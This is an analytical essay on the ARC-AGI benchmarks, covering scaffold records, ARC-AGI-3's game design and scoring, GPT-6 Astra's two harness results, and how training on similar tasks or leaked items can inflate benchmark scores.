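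The next system to set the record, built by the startup Poetiq, was also a refinement loop and ran on Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize verified that it raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose nearly 40 times, from $0.81 to about $31. Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think cost more and scored lower. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) puts it at 45% for $77.16 per task at that time. Poetiq reported a similar gain on Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost of its Gemini system, so the method was not specific to Gemini.

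In February 2026 Johan Land, another independent developer, raised the record to 72.9%.

All of these loops rely on the solved examples to check immediately whether a rule works. Most questions people ask a language model come with nothing similar. According to The Decoder, a news site, Poetiq acknowledges that its ARC solver is specialized, and ARC Prize called the 2025 refinement harnesses "domain-specific".

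### How long each record lasted

The table gives the time between each scaffold's record and the first model to match it without custom software. It includes two ARC-AGI-1 records for comparison. The score for GPT-5.2 Pro comes from IntuitionLabs, a secondary source. Its release date comes from Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog.

| Scaffold | Version | Record | First model to match it | Lead |
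|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, on GPT-4o | 1 | 43%, June 2024 | o3-preview, 75.7%, December 2024 | 6 months |
| Berman, in Python | 1 | 53.6%, December 2024 | o3-preview, 75.7%, December 2024 | 2 weeks |
| Berman, in English | 2 | 29.4%, September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31%, November 2025 | 2 months |
| Poetiq, on Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 54%, 5 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%, 11 December 2025 | 6 days |
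| Land | 2 | 72.9%, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%, February 2026 | 9 days |

These figures depend on the dates chosen. Poetiq announced its result on 20 November, before ARC Prize verified it, and counting from the announcement extends its lead to three weeks. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the cheaper version, scored 52.9%, which is about one puzzle in 120 short of Poetiq's result. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* still placed Poetiq ahead.

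The choice of whether to count the unreleased o3-preview matters even more for the two ARC-AGI-1 records. If only released models count, o3 passed Greenblatt's score in April 2025, ten months after it was set, and narrowly missed Berman's. Grok 4 beat Berman's that summer with about 68%. Either scaffold would therefore have given a company planning its purchases more than half a year's notice.

Models may have taken longer to match later scaffolds. IntuitionLabs lists 95.1% for Imbue's system and 97.9% for Confluence Lab's. Model scores had reached 92.5% by July 2026, and OpenAI's own table in September gave 95.0%, still 0.1 points below Imbue's figure after six months. But teams without access to the withheld tasks normally test themselves on the public ones, and if Imbue's and Confluence Lab's scores come from the public tasks, they should not be ranked with the model scores. Differences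 between scores this high also rest on very few tasks, since 95% of 120 tasks leaves only six unsolved.

A scaffold record was therefore a fair guide to the score that a model would reach within months. This is not very impressive, because each builder improved on one of the strongest models available while companies were releasing much better models every few months. A new model would have overtaken the scaffolds even if no company had ever looked at one. How long a scaffold stayed ahead depended mostly on when the next big release came. Poetiq's lead lasted six days because GPT-5.2 happened to be nearly ready.

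The best model in the summer of 2025 scored about 16%. By late November, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31%, Claude Opus 4.5 37.6% and Deep Think 45%. Someone who extended that trend, without looking at results from scaffolds, would also have expected a model to pass 54% soon.

### Whether the ideas moved or only the scores

In December 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that it expected general improvements from refinement harnesses to "eventually make their way 'behind the API'", meaning into the services that AI companies sell. *ARC-AGI-3* repeats the claim, giving as its example the path from chain-of-thought prompting through OpenAI's own harness to o1.

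Written reasoning is a good example of a gain from scaffolding that later appeared in a model, though this took more than two years, from 2022 to September 2024. Only part of the method carried over, because OpenAI trained its model to reason instead of relying on prompts. People who saw prompting work in 2022 had good reason to think that written reasoning would matter, but they still had to guess how a company would make a model good at it.

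Six or nine days, however, is far too short for a company to study a scaffold, train a model on what it learned and test the result, so OpenAI and Google must have been working in parallel with Poetiq and Land. They could have borrowed from earlier scaffolds, since Berman published his code, but the general idea of proposing, checking and revising was already common among researchers, and the companies didn't need ARC to learn it.

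As a rough test, a new model that has absorbed what a scaffold does should gain little from being run inside it. Poetiq tried this within days of GPT-5.2's release and reported 75% on the public evaluation set, roughly 20 points above the model's own score on the semi-private set. The designers meant scores on the two sets to agree within a point, although models that have seen the public tasks may do better on them. This evidence suggests that GPT-5.2 matched Poetiq's earlier score by becoming a stronger model, not by absorbing the scaffold, which could still add much. The test is not conclusive, because a model that already checks its own work might still gain from further attempts. Nine months later, the choice of harness still changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

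The thesis also relies on selective examples. Test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each puzzle, won the ARC competition in both 2024 and 2025, but no comparable public evidence shows it moving into the leading commercial models. The same is true of the Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 paper prize. It has only seven million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than a commercial language model, and it improves its answer in up to 16 rounds. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. These ideas may yet spread, since the prediction is only that general enough ideas will do so "eventually". But without a deadline, the prediction can't be proved wrong by any given date, and ideas that never spread can be dismissed as not general enough.

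The best evidence that gains from scaffolding can foretell gains in models comes from June 2024. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that more computation at run time would raise his system's score further and that the gains followed clear scaling laws. Six months later, o3-preview also scored higher when it had more computation. Greenblatt was describing his own system, not the next generation of models, but a reader who took the remark seriously would have been less surprised by o3.

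Berman built his first system while o1 was still in preview, and he did not conclude from it that gains from scaffolding foretell gains in models. In 2025 he wrote that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was "obvious in retrospect" as the next step.

### Whether Deep Think counts as a bare model

The nine-day lead over Land depends on counting Gemini 3 Deep Think as a model without a scaffold. Google offers it as a mode of Gemini 3, and customers do not have to build anything. But to solve the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) and Deep Think used 138,000. Outsiders cannot see whether Deep Think's tokens come from a model reasoning at length or from many attempts that another program compares. In the second case, Deep Think would be much like Land's or Poetiq's system, except that Google runs it.

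The same doubt applies to GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Willison's figures, OpenAI charges 12 times as much per token for it as for the ordinary GPT-5.2, which suggests that each answer involves much more processing.

ARC Prize's leaderboard distinguishes models from scaffolded systems by who added the software. Its "model refinements" category covers software that outsiders add to a commercial system, so it excludes anything Google adds itself. That is sensible if the aim is to tell customers what they can buy, but it doesn't show what a model can do alone. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month, only partly helps answer that question, because IntuitionLabs puts it at 69–75%, a range that extends above and below Land's score.

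A hidden scaffold inside Deep Think would be consistent with the Foundation's thesis. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a route in which ideas pass through a company's own harness before they reach the model, so Google would have reached the middle stage. But a hidden scaffold would make this route hard to test, because nobody outside the company can tell when an idea moves from one stage to the next.

### Did ARC-AGI-2 signal coding agents?

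*ARC-AGI-3* also states that progress on ARC-AGI-2 "precisely corroborated" the reasoning ability of current models, and that this ability allowed coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to find a large market. The Foundation wrote this in 2026, and its launch post for ARC-AGI-2 contains no forecast about programming.

The order of events does not support the claim. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, a month before ARC-AGI-2 came out, and OpenAI released Codex that spring. By September, Anthropic said that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. That same month, Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, listed ARC-AGI-2 scores of 8.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, barely above what the designers call noise. Grok 4 scored highest, at about 16%, and The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5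 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* puts GPT-5 at 9.9%, so anyone using ARC-AGI-2 to pick the company with the most promising coding agent would have chosen xAI.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply only in November and December, when programmers had already been paying for coding agents for months. The jump doesn't seem to reflect a large improvement in coding agents that winter either, because scores on programming tests rose only slightly. In the table that OpenAI published with GPT-5.2, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 76.3% for GPT-5.1 to 80.0%, and the score on the harder SWE-Bench Pro rose from 50.8% to 55.6%. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI reported a rise from 17.6% to 52.9%. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were level on SWE-bench Verified, although Gemini's ARC-AGI-2 score was nearly twice as high.

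Defenders could answer that fixing a single bug is a poor measure of an agent that works for hours, and that users noticed an improvement that did not show up in these tests. This may be true, but they would then need a measure of long programming jobs that rose with ARC-AGI-2, or preferably after it. Any two series that climb during a year of rapid progress will seem related, as almost any two unsaturated benchmarks would have in 2025.

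A common cause is still plausible. A coding agent corrects its program when a test fails, just as Berman's system corrects a rule that fails on a solved example. In both cases a computer can check the answer, so companies can also train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning. Programming meets both of ARC Prize's conditions for reliable reasoning, ample training data and checkable answers, but that was already apparent by late 2025. For other fields the conditions amount to a forecast, and in December 2025 ARC Prize said it expected a steady run of new results over the next 12 to 24 months.

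## ARC-AGI-3: a prediction made in advance

ARC Prize said that its first two benchmarks had predicted breakthroughs, but it said so after the breakthroughs had happened. ARC-AGI-3 allows a fairer test because ARC Prize described what AI lacked in advance. At the launch on 25 March 2026, it wrote that the new benchmark "points to what's next", meaning the gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations. The leading models scored well under 1% at the time. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%.

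### What the makers committed themselves to

The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four abilities that the benchmark tests:

- Exploration: getting information by acting, because nobody supplies it.
- Modelling: turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- Goal-setting: working out what to aim for without being told.
- Planning and execution: finding a route to the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

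Like ARC-AGI-1 and 2, ARC-AGI-3 tests modelling. The launch statement emphasised that the player must now also find the examples and decide what counts as winning.

Chollet and his colleagues argue that reasoning models are tied to their training data. If they are right, a bigger or better-trained model of the existing kind should not suddenly do well on games that the designers tried to make unlike anything in that data.

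The prediction is fairly specific about which abilities are missing, but the paper doesn't forecast which method will supply them or when. Its clearest dated forecast is that 2026 would bring significant progress on harnesses. It does define success. A system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency, on average, across all the private games the first time it encounters them. At launch, ARC Prize also said that saturating the benchmark would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

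### A game without instructions

The benchmark has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 reserved for ARC Prize's competition. On each turn the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, the actions may include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

In an invented level, the screen shows a white square, a grey wall that cuts the room in two, an orange tile, and a hollow outline beyond the wall. The player tries the keys and finds that four of them move the square (exploration). When the square crosses the orange tile, the wall disappears, and the player has to notice this and remember it as a rule (modelling). The player guesses that the goal is to reach the outline, because the square would fit it exactly (goal-setting), and then works out the shortest route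 there that crosses the tile (planning). On the next level, the wall might return after ten moves, so the player would have to combine the old rule with a new one.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, judging two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

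The designers also wanted to make blind search useless. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the top two entries both tried as many actions as they could and relied on chance to reach a win. The winner, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, which built a map of every screen it had reached, scored 6.71%. For the final benchmark, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they tolerated some luck on the opening levels.

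### How the score works

ARC Prize compares the number of actions that a system takes on a level with the number that a typical person took on first seeing it. Exploration counts, so the player pays for every key pressed just to see what it does. Reasoning between moves is free, however long it takes. If *h* is the human count and *a* the system's count, the score for a completed level is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

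When a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%. With 100 actions it would get 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the sixth a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes the first five levels and fails the sixth gets at most 15/21, or 71%, however quickly it played. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

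Testing a leading model costs tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops a run once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A level finished exactly at that limit earns (1/5)², or 4%. The 1% score in the example above, which ARC Prize itself uses, therefore can't occur on its official leaderboard, because the run would end at 50 actions and earn nothing.

ARC Prize calls the effect of this cut-off negligible because such slow play earns almost no credit anyway, but that is true only of the level where the run ends. Players must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on level 2 also gets no credit for levels 3 to 6, which carry 18/21 of the game's weight. A model that learns the rules slowly but would then play well loses most of its score. It isn't clear how often this happens, but the cut-off could make gradual improvement look sudden.

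### The April 2026 rescoring

Three weeks after the launch, ARC Prize changed the scoring in two ways, which its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. First, it replaced the second-best player with the median player as the human baseline for each level. In at least one level, an early blind choice could put the shortest solution out of reach, so the comparison with a very fast player partly measured luck. Second, it raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% so that good levels could make up for a bad one. Some people had easily beaten the baseline on every level but one and still finished below 100%.

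The median covers only people who completed the level, and when their number is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle runs. If two or three people finished a level, the median is still the second-best run, so the new baseline may be the same as the old one on the hardest levels.

ARC Prize estimated that scores rose by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. In the March edition of the technical paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. In the April edition, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. These changes are too small to explain what happened over the summer.

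The 115% cap applies after squaring, as in the formula above. In its online documentation, ARC Prize squares the ratio *h/a* and then limits the result to 1.15, and the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum. The paper's formula instead caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132% for a level and looks like a mistake.

Whether the cap applies before or after squaring matters when a system does badly on one level. Suppose a system reaches the cap on the first five levels of a six-level game. If the cap applies after squaring, the system can take about 26% more actions than the median person on the last level and still score 100% for the game. If the cap applies before squaring, it can take more than twice as many actions as the median person. Either way, ARC Prize isn't quite right to say that a score of 100% would mean the AI had matched the median person on every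 level.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize announced the benchmark with figures of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI, which The Decoder pointed out are not on the same scale. The AI figure is an efficiency score, while the human figure, as with ARC-AGI-2, means only that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it.

ARC Prize has published all 342 recorded attempts by people on the 25 public games. Players completed the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. The participants were members of the public paid for a 90-minute session, and some gave up early, so 42% probably understates what people can do when they persist. Still, under the scoring used for models, a typical participant would have scored far below 100%.

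The forum writer momom2 calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers picked the measure that gave the most dramatic result, and adds that the score shows little more than whether a system matches the best humans. The complaint is fair about the headline, but the part about the best humans is out of date, since the median person has been the baseline since April. The choice of human baseline also can't account for a large difference between two models, because ARC Prize scores both against the same one.

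### From 0.5% to 62.7%

ARC Prize's published scores on the semi-private games rose as follows, all under what it now calls the Standard harness:

| Date | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

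The conditions seem to have stayed much the same. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no change to the scoring after 14 April, and ARC Prize was still describing the same rules in November. According to the launch prompt, a model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. That fits the later description of the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward whatever notes it writes.

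ARC Prize's testing policy limits every semi-private run to $10,000, but Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098, and its run with reasoning switched off cost nearly $50,000. Either the limit doesn't cover ARC-AGI-3 or the policy is out of date. Astra's best Standard run was also its cheapest, so spending more did not improve its score.

ARC Prize reports single runs, not averages, so a difference of a point or two means little. The differences in the table are much larger and appear across successive models from two companies, so a fluke or a trick specific to one developer is unlikely.

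### What the Duke harness showed

ARC Prize decided at launch to keep custom software off its official leaderboard, after learning from early partners how much such software could do. A few dozen game screens of 4,096 cells each soon fill a model's context window, so a team at Duke University wrote a harness that, instead of showing the model everything, let it write Python programs to look up earlier moves and extract what it needed. The team worked with three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and its system solved all three with about as many actions as people take. Symbolica AI, a startup, solved the same games with a main program that delegated all play to subordinate agents, which sent back short written summaries.

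ARC Prize then ran the partners' harnesses on public games that the researchers hadn't seen. In these runs, Claude Opus 4.6 with the Duke harness scored 97.1% on a variant of tr87 and 0.0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models can read the screens well enough, since they win with the right strategy. It also concludes that harnesses are a poor measure of progress, because success on games that their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

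The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow from this example, because tr87 was not among the three games the Duke team worked with. If the team hadn't seen it, the harness carried over to one new game, tr87, where it scored 97.1%, and failed to carry over to another, bp35. tr87 is also easier, since half of the people who tried it completed it, compared with one in seven for bp35. The harness may just have helped on the easier game, as one would expect of something that improves memory without adding much insight.

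Other results suggest that giving a model memory and tools is not enough on its own. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an adaptation of OpenClaw, an agent program, which had both and scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. DreamTeam, a system in which six agents build and revise a working model of the game, scored 38.1% that month. Another system, whose weights keep changing as it moves from game to game, has a reported score of 63.1%. ARC Prize doesn't verify these scores by default, and they can't readily be compared with semi-private ones. ARC Prize called the public games easier in its technical paper, but in its later testing policy it called them harder and said it expected models to score higher on the semi-private set. The change may reflect how models have actually scored.

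### Two scores for Astra

In late July, OpenAI objected to the official test in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low, because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. No leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

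ARC Prize published Astra's results five weeks later. The 99.9% came from a harness called the Provider Adapter, which had exactly these two features, while the 62.7% came from the Standard harness.

There is a good case for the lower figure. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and it is the only condition under which Astra can be compared with the earlier scores in the table. The model gets all the information it needs and has to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize argues a future AGI should be able to do.

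The case for the higher figure is that human players could remember their earlier thinking between moves and didn't have to rely only on written notes. Keeping a model's reasoning removes a handicap without giving it any information about the games, so this is not the kind of hand-crafted strategy that ARC Prize wanted to exclude. Customers can use the same features. In runs where both harnesses solved the game, the Provider Adapter used about half as many tokens and took less than a third of the time.

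Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the Provider Adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers. This is only partly right. Rivals can't use OpenAI's memory features, and even ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning. But ARC Prize's policy defines the harness as whatever context management a provider has designed, so another company could be tested with its own. The comparison would then be between whole products, so it would be hard to tell how much of a difference came from the model.

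Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort are more informative than either headline score. Under the Standard harness they range from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter they range only from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the lowest score is from the run with reasoning effort set to "none". If Astra had found the games difficult, more reasoning should have helped in both conditions, but it made a large difference only when the model had to maintain its own notes. So 62.7% seems to measure mainly how well Astra keeps track of a game through notes, while 99.9% is closer to a measure of how well it learns a game. The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter figure is more relevant to deciding whether AI can now do what the makers said it couldn't.

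### Did the missing abilities arrive?

Astra has more or less met the target that ARC-AGI-3's makers set. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepts that it "clears this bar". The paper's target was an average across all the private games, but the published result covers the 55 semi-private ones.

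The comparison leaves out thinking time and money. Astra's best runs cost roughly $340 to $475 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence also excluded computing costs, so the omission is consistent with the ARC-AGI series, but it makes for a narrow definition of "efficient".

In September, ARC Prize disclosed that before the launch it had also expected efficiency to keep separating AI from people, with AI needing far more exploration even on games it could solve. That expectation was wrong. Leading models' performance was almost all-or-nothing, and once a model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize deserves credit for volunteering this, but it misjudged efficiency, which is the basis of the benchmark's whole scoring system.

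The result also casts doubt on their theory of reasoning models, unless Astra had practised, because the games were supposed to be a new domain. ARC Prize now reports "meaningful progress towards generalization". Its evidence includes the notes Astra wrote while playing, which a system that had only memorized moves would not need. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand for a set of mechanisms that grow and shrink, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In another, it recorded the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything, and which way it was facing.

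Astra might still have learned in training how games of this kind work. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could raise scores by training on many imitation games, and ARC Prize has made these easy to produce. Its free software runs games at more than 2,000 frames per second, and its documentation includes a lesson on building new ones. The designers tried to guard against this by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. But ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained it on similar games, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its score reflects broad learning ability or practice at small grid puzzles.

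Other tests of learning on the fly would help to settle this. On the most relevant one, Epoch AI's EBR-bench, models were still not learning much from practice in July 2026, even as scores on ARC-AGI-3 were climbing. This suggests that the summer's gains were narrower than "explore, learn and adapt" implies. But the tests require different kinds of learning. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to carry a few rules from one level to the next, while in EBR-bench it has to use lessons from one long game to play the next one better. The July result also predates Astra. If Astra gets better at EBR-bench's board game with practice, the case for a broad shift becomes much stronger, but if it doesn't, the gains on ARC-AGI-3 mostly reflect progress on compact, predictable games.

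Pokémon is weaker evidence for OpenAI's side than it looks, because guides to the game are all over the web and a model can finish it by drawing on what it has read. The same model could still score low on unfamiliar games, although OpenAI's two settings showed that memory was also a large part of the problem.

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Live Science. Under the Standard harness, the rise looks more like a very steep climb, since Opus 5 had already scored 30% six weeks earlier. The near-perfect score looks like a step partly because ARC Prize introduced the Provider Adapter along with Astra's results, so there is no official Provider Adapter score from before September to compare it with.

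As a prediction, the March launch did better than anything ARC Prize wrote before o1. ARC Prize named abilities that leading models lacked, and within six months a model showed them on ARC Prize's own benchmark. But ARC Prize had chosen games that models failed, and it did not predict how or when they would succeed. Someone who read the paper in March would have known which abilities to watch for, but would have expected them to take longer to appear and AI to need far more moves than people to win.

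### Plans for a fourth version

ARC Prize concedes that the games are a small, tidy world with fixed rules and goals set in advance. In September 2026 it said it was "actively exploring" what the next generation of benchmarks should measure, and mentioned two candidates: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and open-ended innovation, where there is no set goal to discover. It gave no name, design or release date for a new benchmark.

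Case and Danger are more definite. Their paper about a puzzle-solving program that uses no neural networks, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, refers to "ARC-AGI-4" as a test of open-ended innovation. But they are outside authors, and ARC Prize's own statement describes innovation as one possibility among several. Under its testing policy, new versions come out roughly once a year. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both appeared in March, so a spring 2027 release would fit the pattern, but ARC Prize hasn't promised one.

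## Whether a higher score means the ability has grown

Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra had practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Similar doubts apply to most benchmark scores, because a score can rise for at least four reasons:

- General gain: the system has become better at many kinds of problem, including the kind in the benchmark.
- Leaked items: the system saw the test tasks or their answers in training.
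- Practice on similar tasks: the system trained on a great many tasks of the same kind, though not on the test tasks themselves.
- A purpose-built solver: engineers designed the system for this one test, and it can do little or nothing else.

The original score looks the same in all four cases, so one has to test the system on something else:

| Cause | Score on new tasks of the same kind | Score on other kinds of task | Further sign |
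|---|---|---|---|
| General gain | High | Rises too | Users notice an improvement in their own work |
| Leaked items | Clearly lower | No change | Small changes to a task produce wrong answers |
| Practice on similar tasks | High | Little change | Scores drop when the rules or format change |
| Purpose-built solver | Usually high | None, since it can't attempt them | It fails without its test-specific parts |

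Several causes can raise one model's score at once. The clearest way to separate them would be to train two copies of the model, one with the puzzles and one without, and compare them on many tests. Only AI companies can do this with their largest models, and ARC Prize had no such comparison for o3-preview, which OpenAI had trained on ARC tasks.

### Testing for leaks with new items

The simplest check is to test models on new problems of the same kind. In 2024, a team at Scale AI did this for school arithmetic, writing about 1,200 problems, called GSM1k, to match a public set that models had probably seen. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading ones scored about the same. That year, researchers at Apple made GSM-Symbolic by altering the names and numbers in existing problems. They also found that adding one irrelevant remark to a problem could lower scores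 sharply.

ARC Prize can run a similar check because it holds back its semi-private tasks. In June 2025 Sapient, a Singapore research lab, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network, and claimed that it scored 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 semi-private tasks. ARC Prize thought that a system fitted too closely to the public set could have dropped to 10% or less, so it accepted the result as mostly genuine. The nine-point drop is hard to interpret because the semi-private tasks are somewhat harder and a score on 100 tasks can easily be off by five points.

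When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, its testing policy requires the public and semi-private scores to agree within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also tracks the gap between the two scores over time. If it narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a system solves nearly everything in both sets, so this warning is least useful for the strongest models. A model that has practised on similar tasks may also show no gap, since it should do well on both sets.

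### How practice makes unseen puzzles familiar

Chollet and colleagues call this last problem "knowledge overfitting". They think it has affected both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, although ARC Prize kept the official test tasks off the web. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could bring it about:

1. The company has a model generate new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
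3. A program checks the answers and discards the reasoning that led to wrong ones.
4. The company trains the model on the reasoning that worked, then repeats the process with the improved model.

In one puzzle from Chollet's 2019 paper, a red shape slides towards a blue one. The model might invent similar puzzles in which shapes slide towards a wall, leave a trail, or stop at a gap. If a private task then has shapes that slide and change colour on contact, the model has never seen that task but has solved many like it. ARC Prize argues that this process can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the whole field so densely that a model needs little or no adaptation during the test. The process depends on a reliable check, which is easier to arrange for puzzles with exact answers than for essays or business plans.

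The winning entry in the 2025 competition suggests that such practice helps even with fully private tasks. Nvidia's NVARC team made heavy use of synthetic puzzles and retrained its model during the test. The model had only four billion parameters but scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the best commercial score of that summer. It is unclear how much the synthetic puzzles and the retraining each contributed to the score.

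The effect of practice is easier to isolate in small networks. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that a developer called mvakde trained from scratch on ARC-style puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks. When mvakde trained it on each task separately, so that it couldn't learn from other puzzles, the score fell to 20%. More than half of the score therefore depended on practice with other puzzles, even without the millions of extra tasks that a large company could generate.

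### What Gemini's colour names prove

ARC Prize's main evidence that a commercial model had learned from ARC data comes from its tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and ARC Prize's prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which digit stands for which colour. Yet Gemini's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours match the code ARC uses to display grids to people. Gemini is unlikely to have taken them from a common convention, because in the standard code for computer terminals 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

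This is good evidence that Gemini had learned ARC's colour code and recognised the format from the digits alone. It doesn't show that any private task was in the model's training data, since the public tasks use the same code and anyone can download them. It also doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles, because the model could have learned the code from web pages about ARC.

It also doesn't show how much the familiarity helped, because knowing that 3 is green doesn't tell a solver why a shape moved. ARC Prize believes this kind of overfitting has raised scores, but it was "not precisely sure how much" and could not tell whether the companies had done it on purpose (ARC Prize, 2025). A better test would be to swap the digits, or replace them with letters, and see whether the score falls. The rules would stay the same for nearly every puzzle, so a large fall would mean the model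 relied on the familiar form.

Each new ARC version also retests models that did well on the previous one. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. mvakde concludes from drops like this that language models learn to solve ARC puzzles, not to reason in general, and that scores depend largely on how much synthetic data the companies use. The second claim is a guess, as mvakde partly acknowledges.

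A fall in score between versions of a benchmark shows that a model's ability was limited, but not whether practice or general reasoning produced it. Practice is a plausible explanation, but the fall alone doesn't establish it, because the newer version may also be harder. ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine more rules than ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and a student who can solve two-step algebra problems but not five-step ones still knows some algebra. Claude Opus 4.6 fell even further, from about 70% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC-AGI-3 games also required it to keep track of long records of moves.

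### Small solvers with high scores

Purpose-built solvers make it easier to tell whether a higher score means the ability has grown. All the ARC-AGI-1 scores in this table are from the public evaluation set, and each solver had two attempts per test grid.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% (public) |
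| HRM | 27 million | 41% | 2% (semi-private) |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, which starts each puzzle with a blank network and trains it only on that puzzle. For about 20 minutes, it searches for the shortest description that reproduces all the given grids, and its answer is whatever that description produces for the missing grid. The idea is that a short description has to use the puzzle's rule, because listing every cell would take more space.

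CompressARC comes close to Chollet's ideal of a solver with hardly any experience, but its designers built a good deal of knowledge about ARC into the network. The network treats colours as interchangeable and rotated or mirrored grids as equivalent, and it has a built-in operation for shifting things by one cell. When Liao and Gu gave an ordinary image-processing network the same conditions, it solved only 0.75% of the puzzles. Chollet's definition counts built-in knowledge against a system, so CompressARC is less impressive by that definition than its lack of training data suggests.

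In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) on ARC tasks and 160 related ones, with 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted versions of each. The training data included the solved examples from the evaluation tasks, but not the answers to the test grids. The rules allow this because every test-taker gets those examples.

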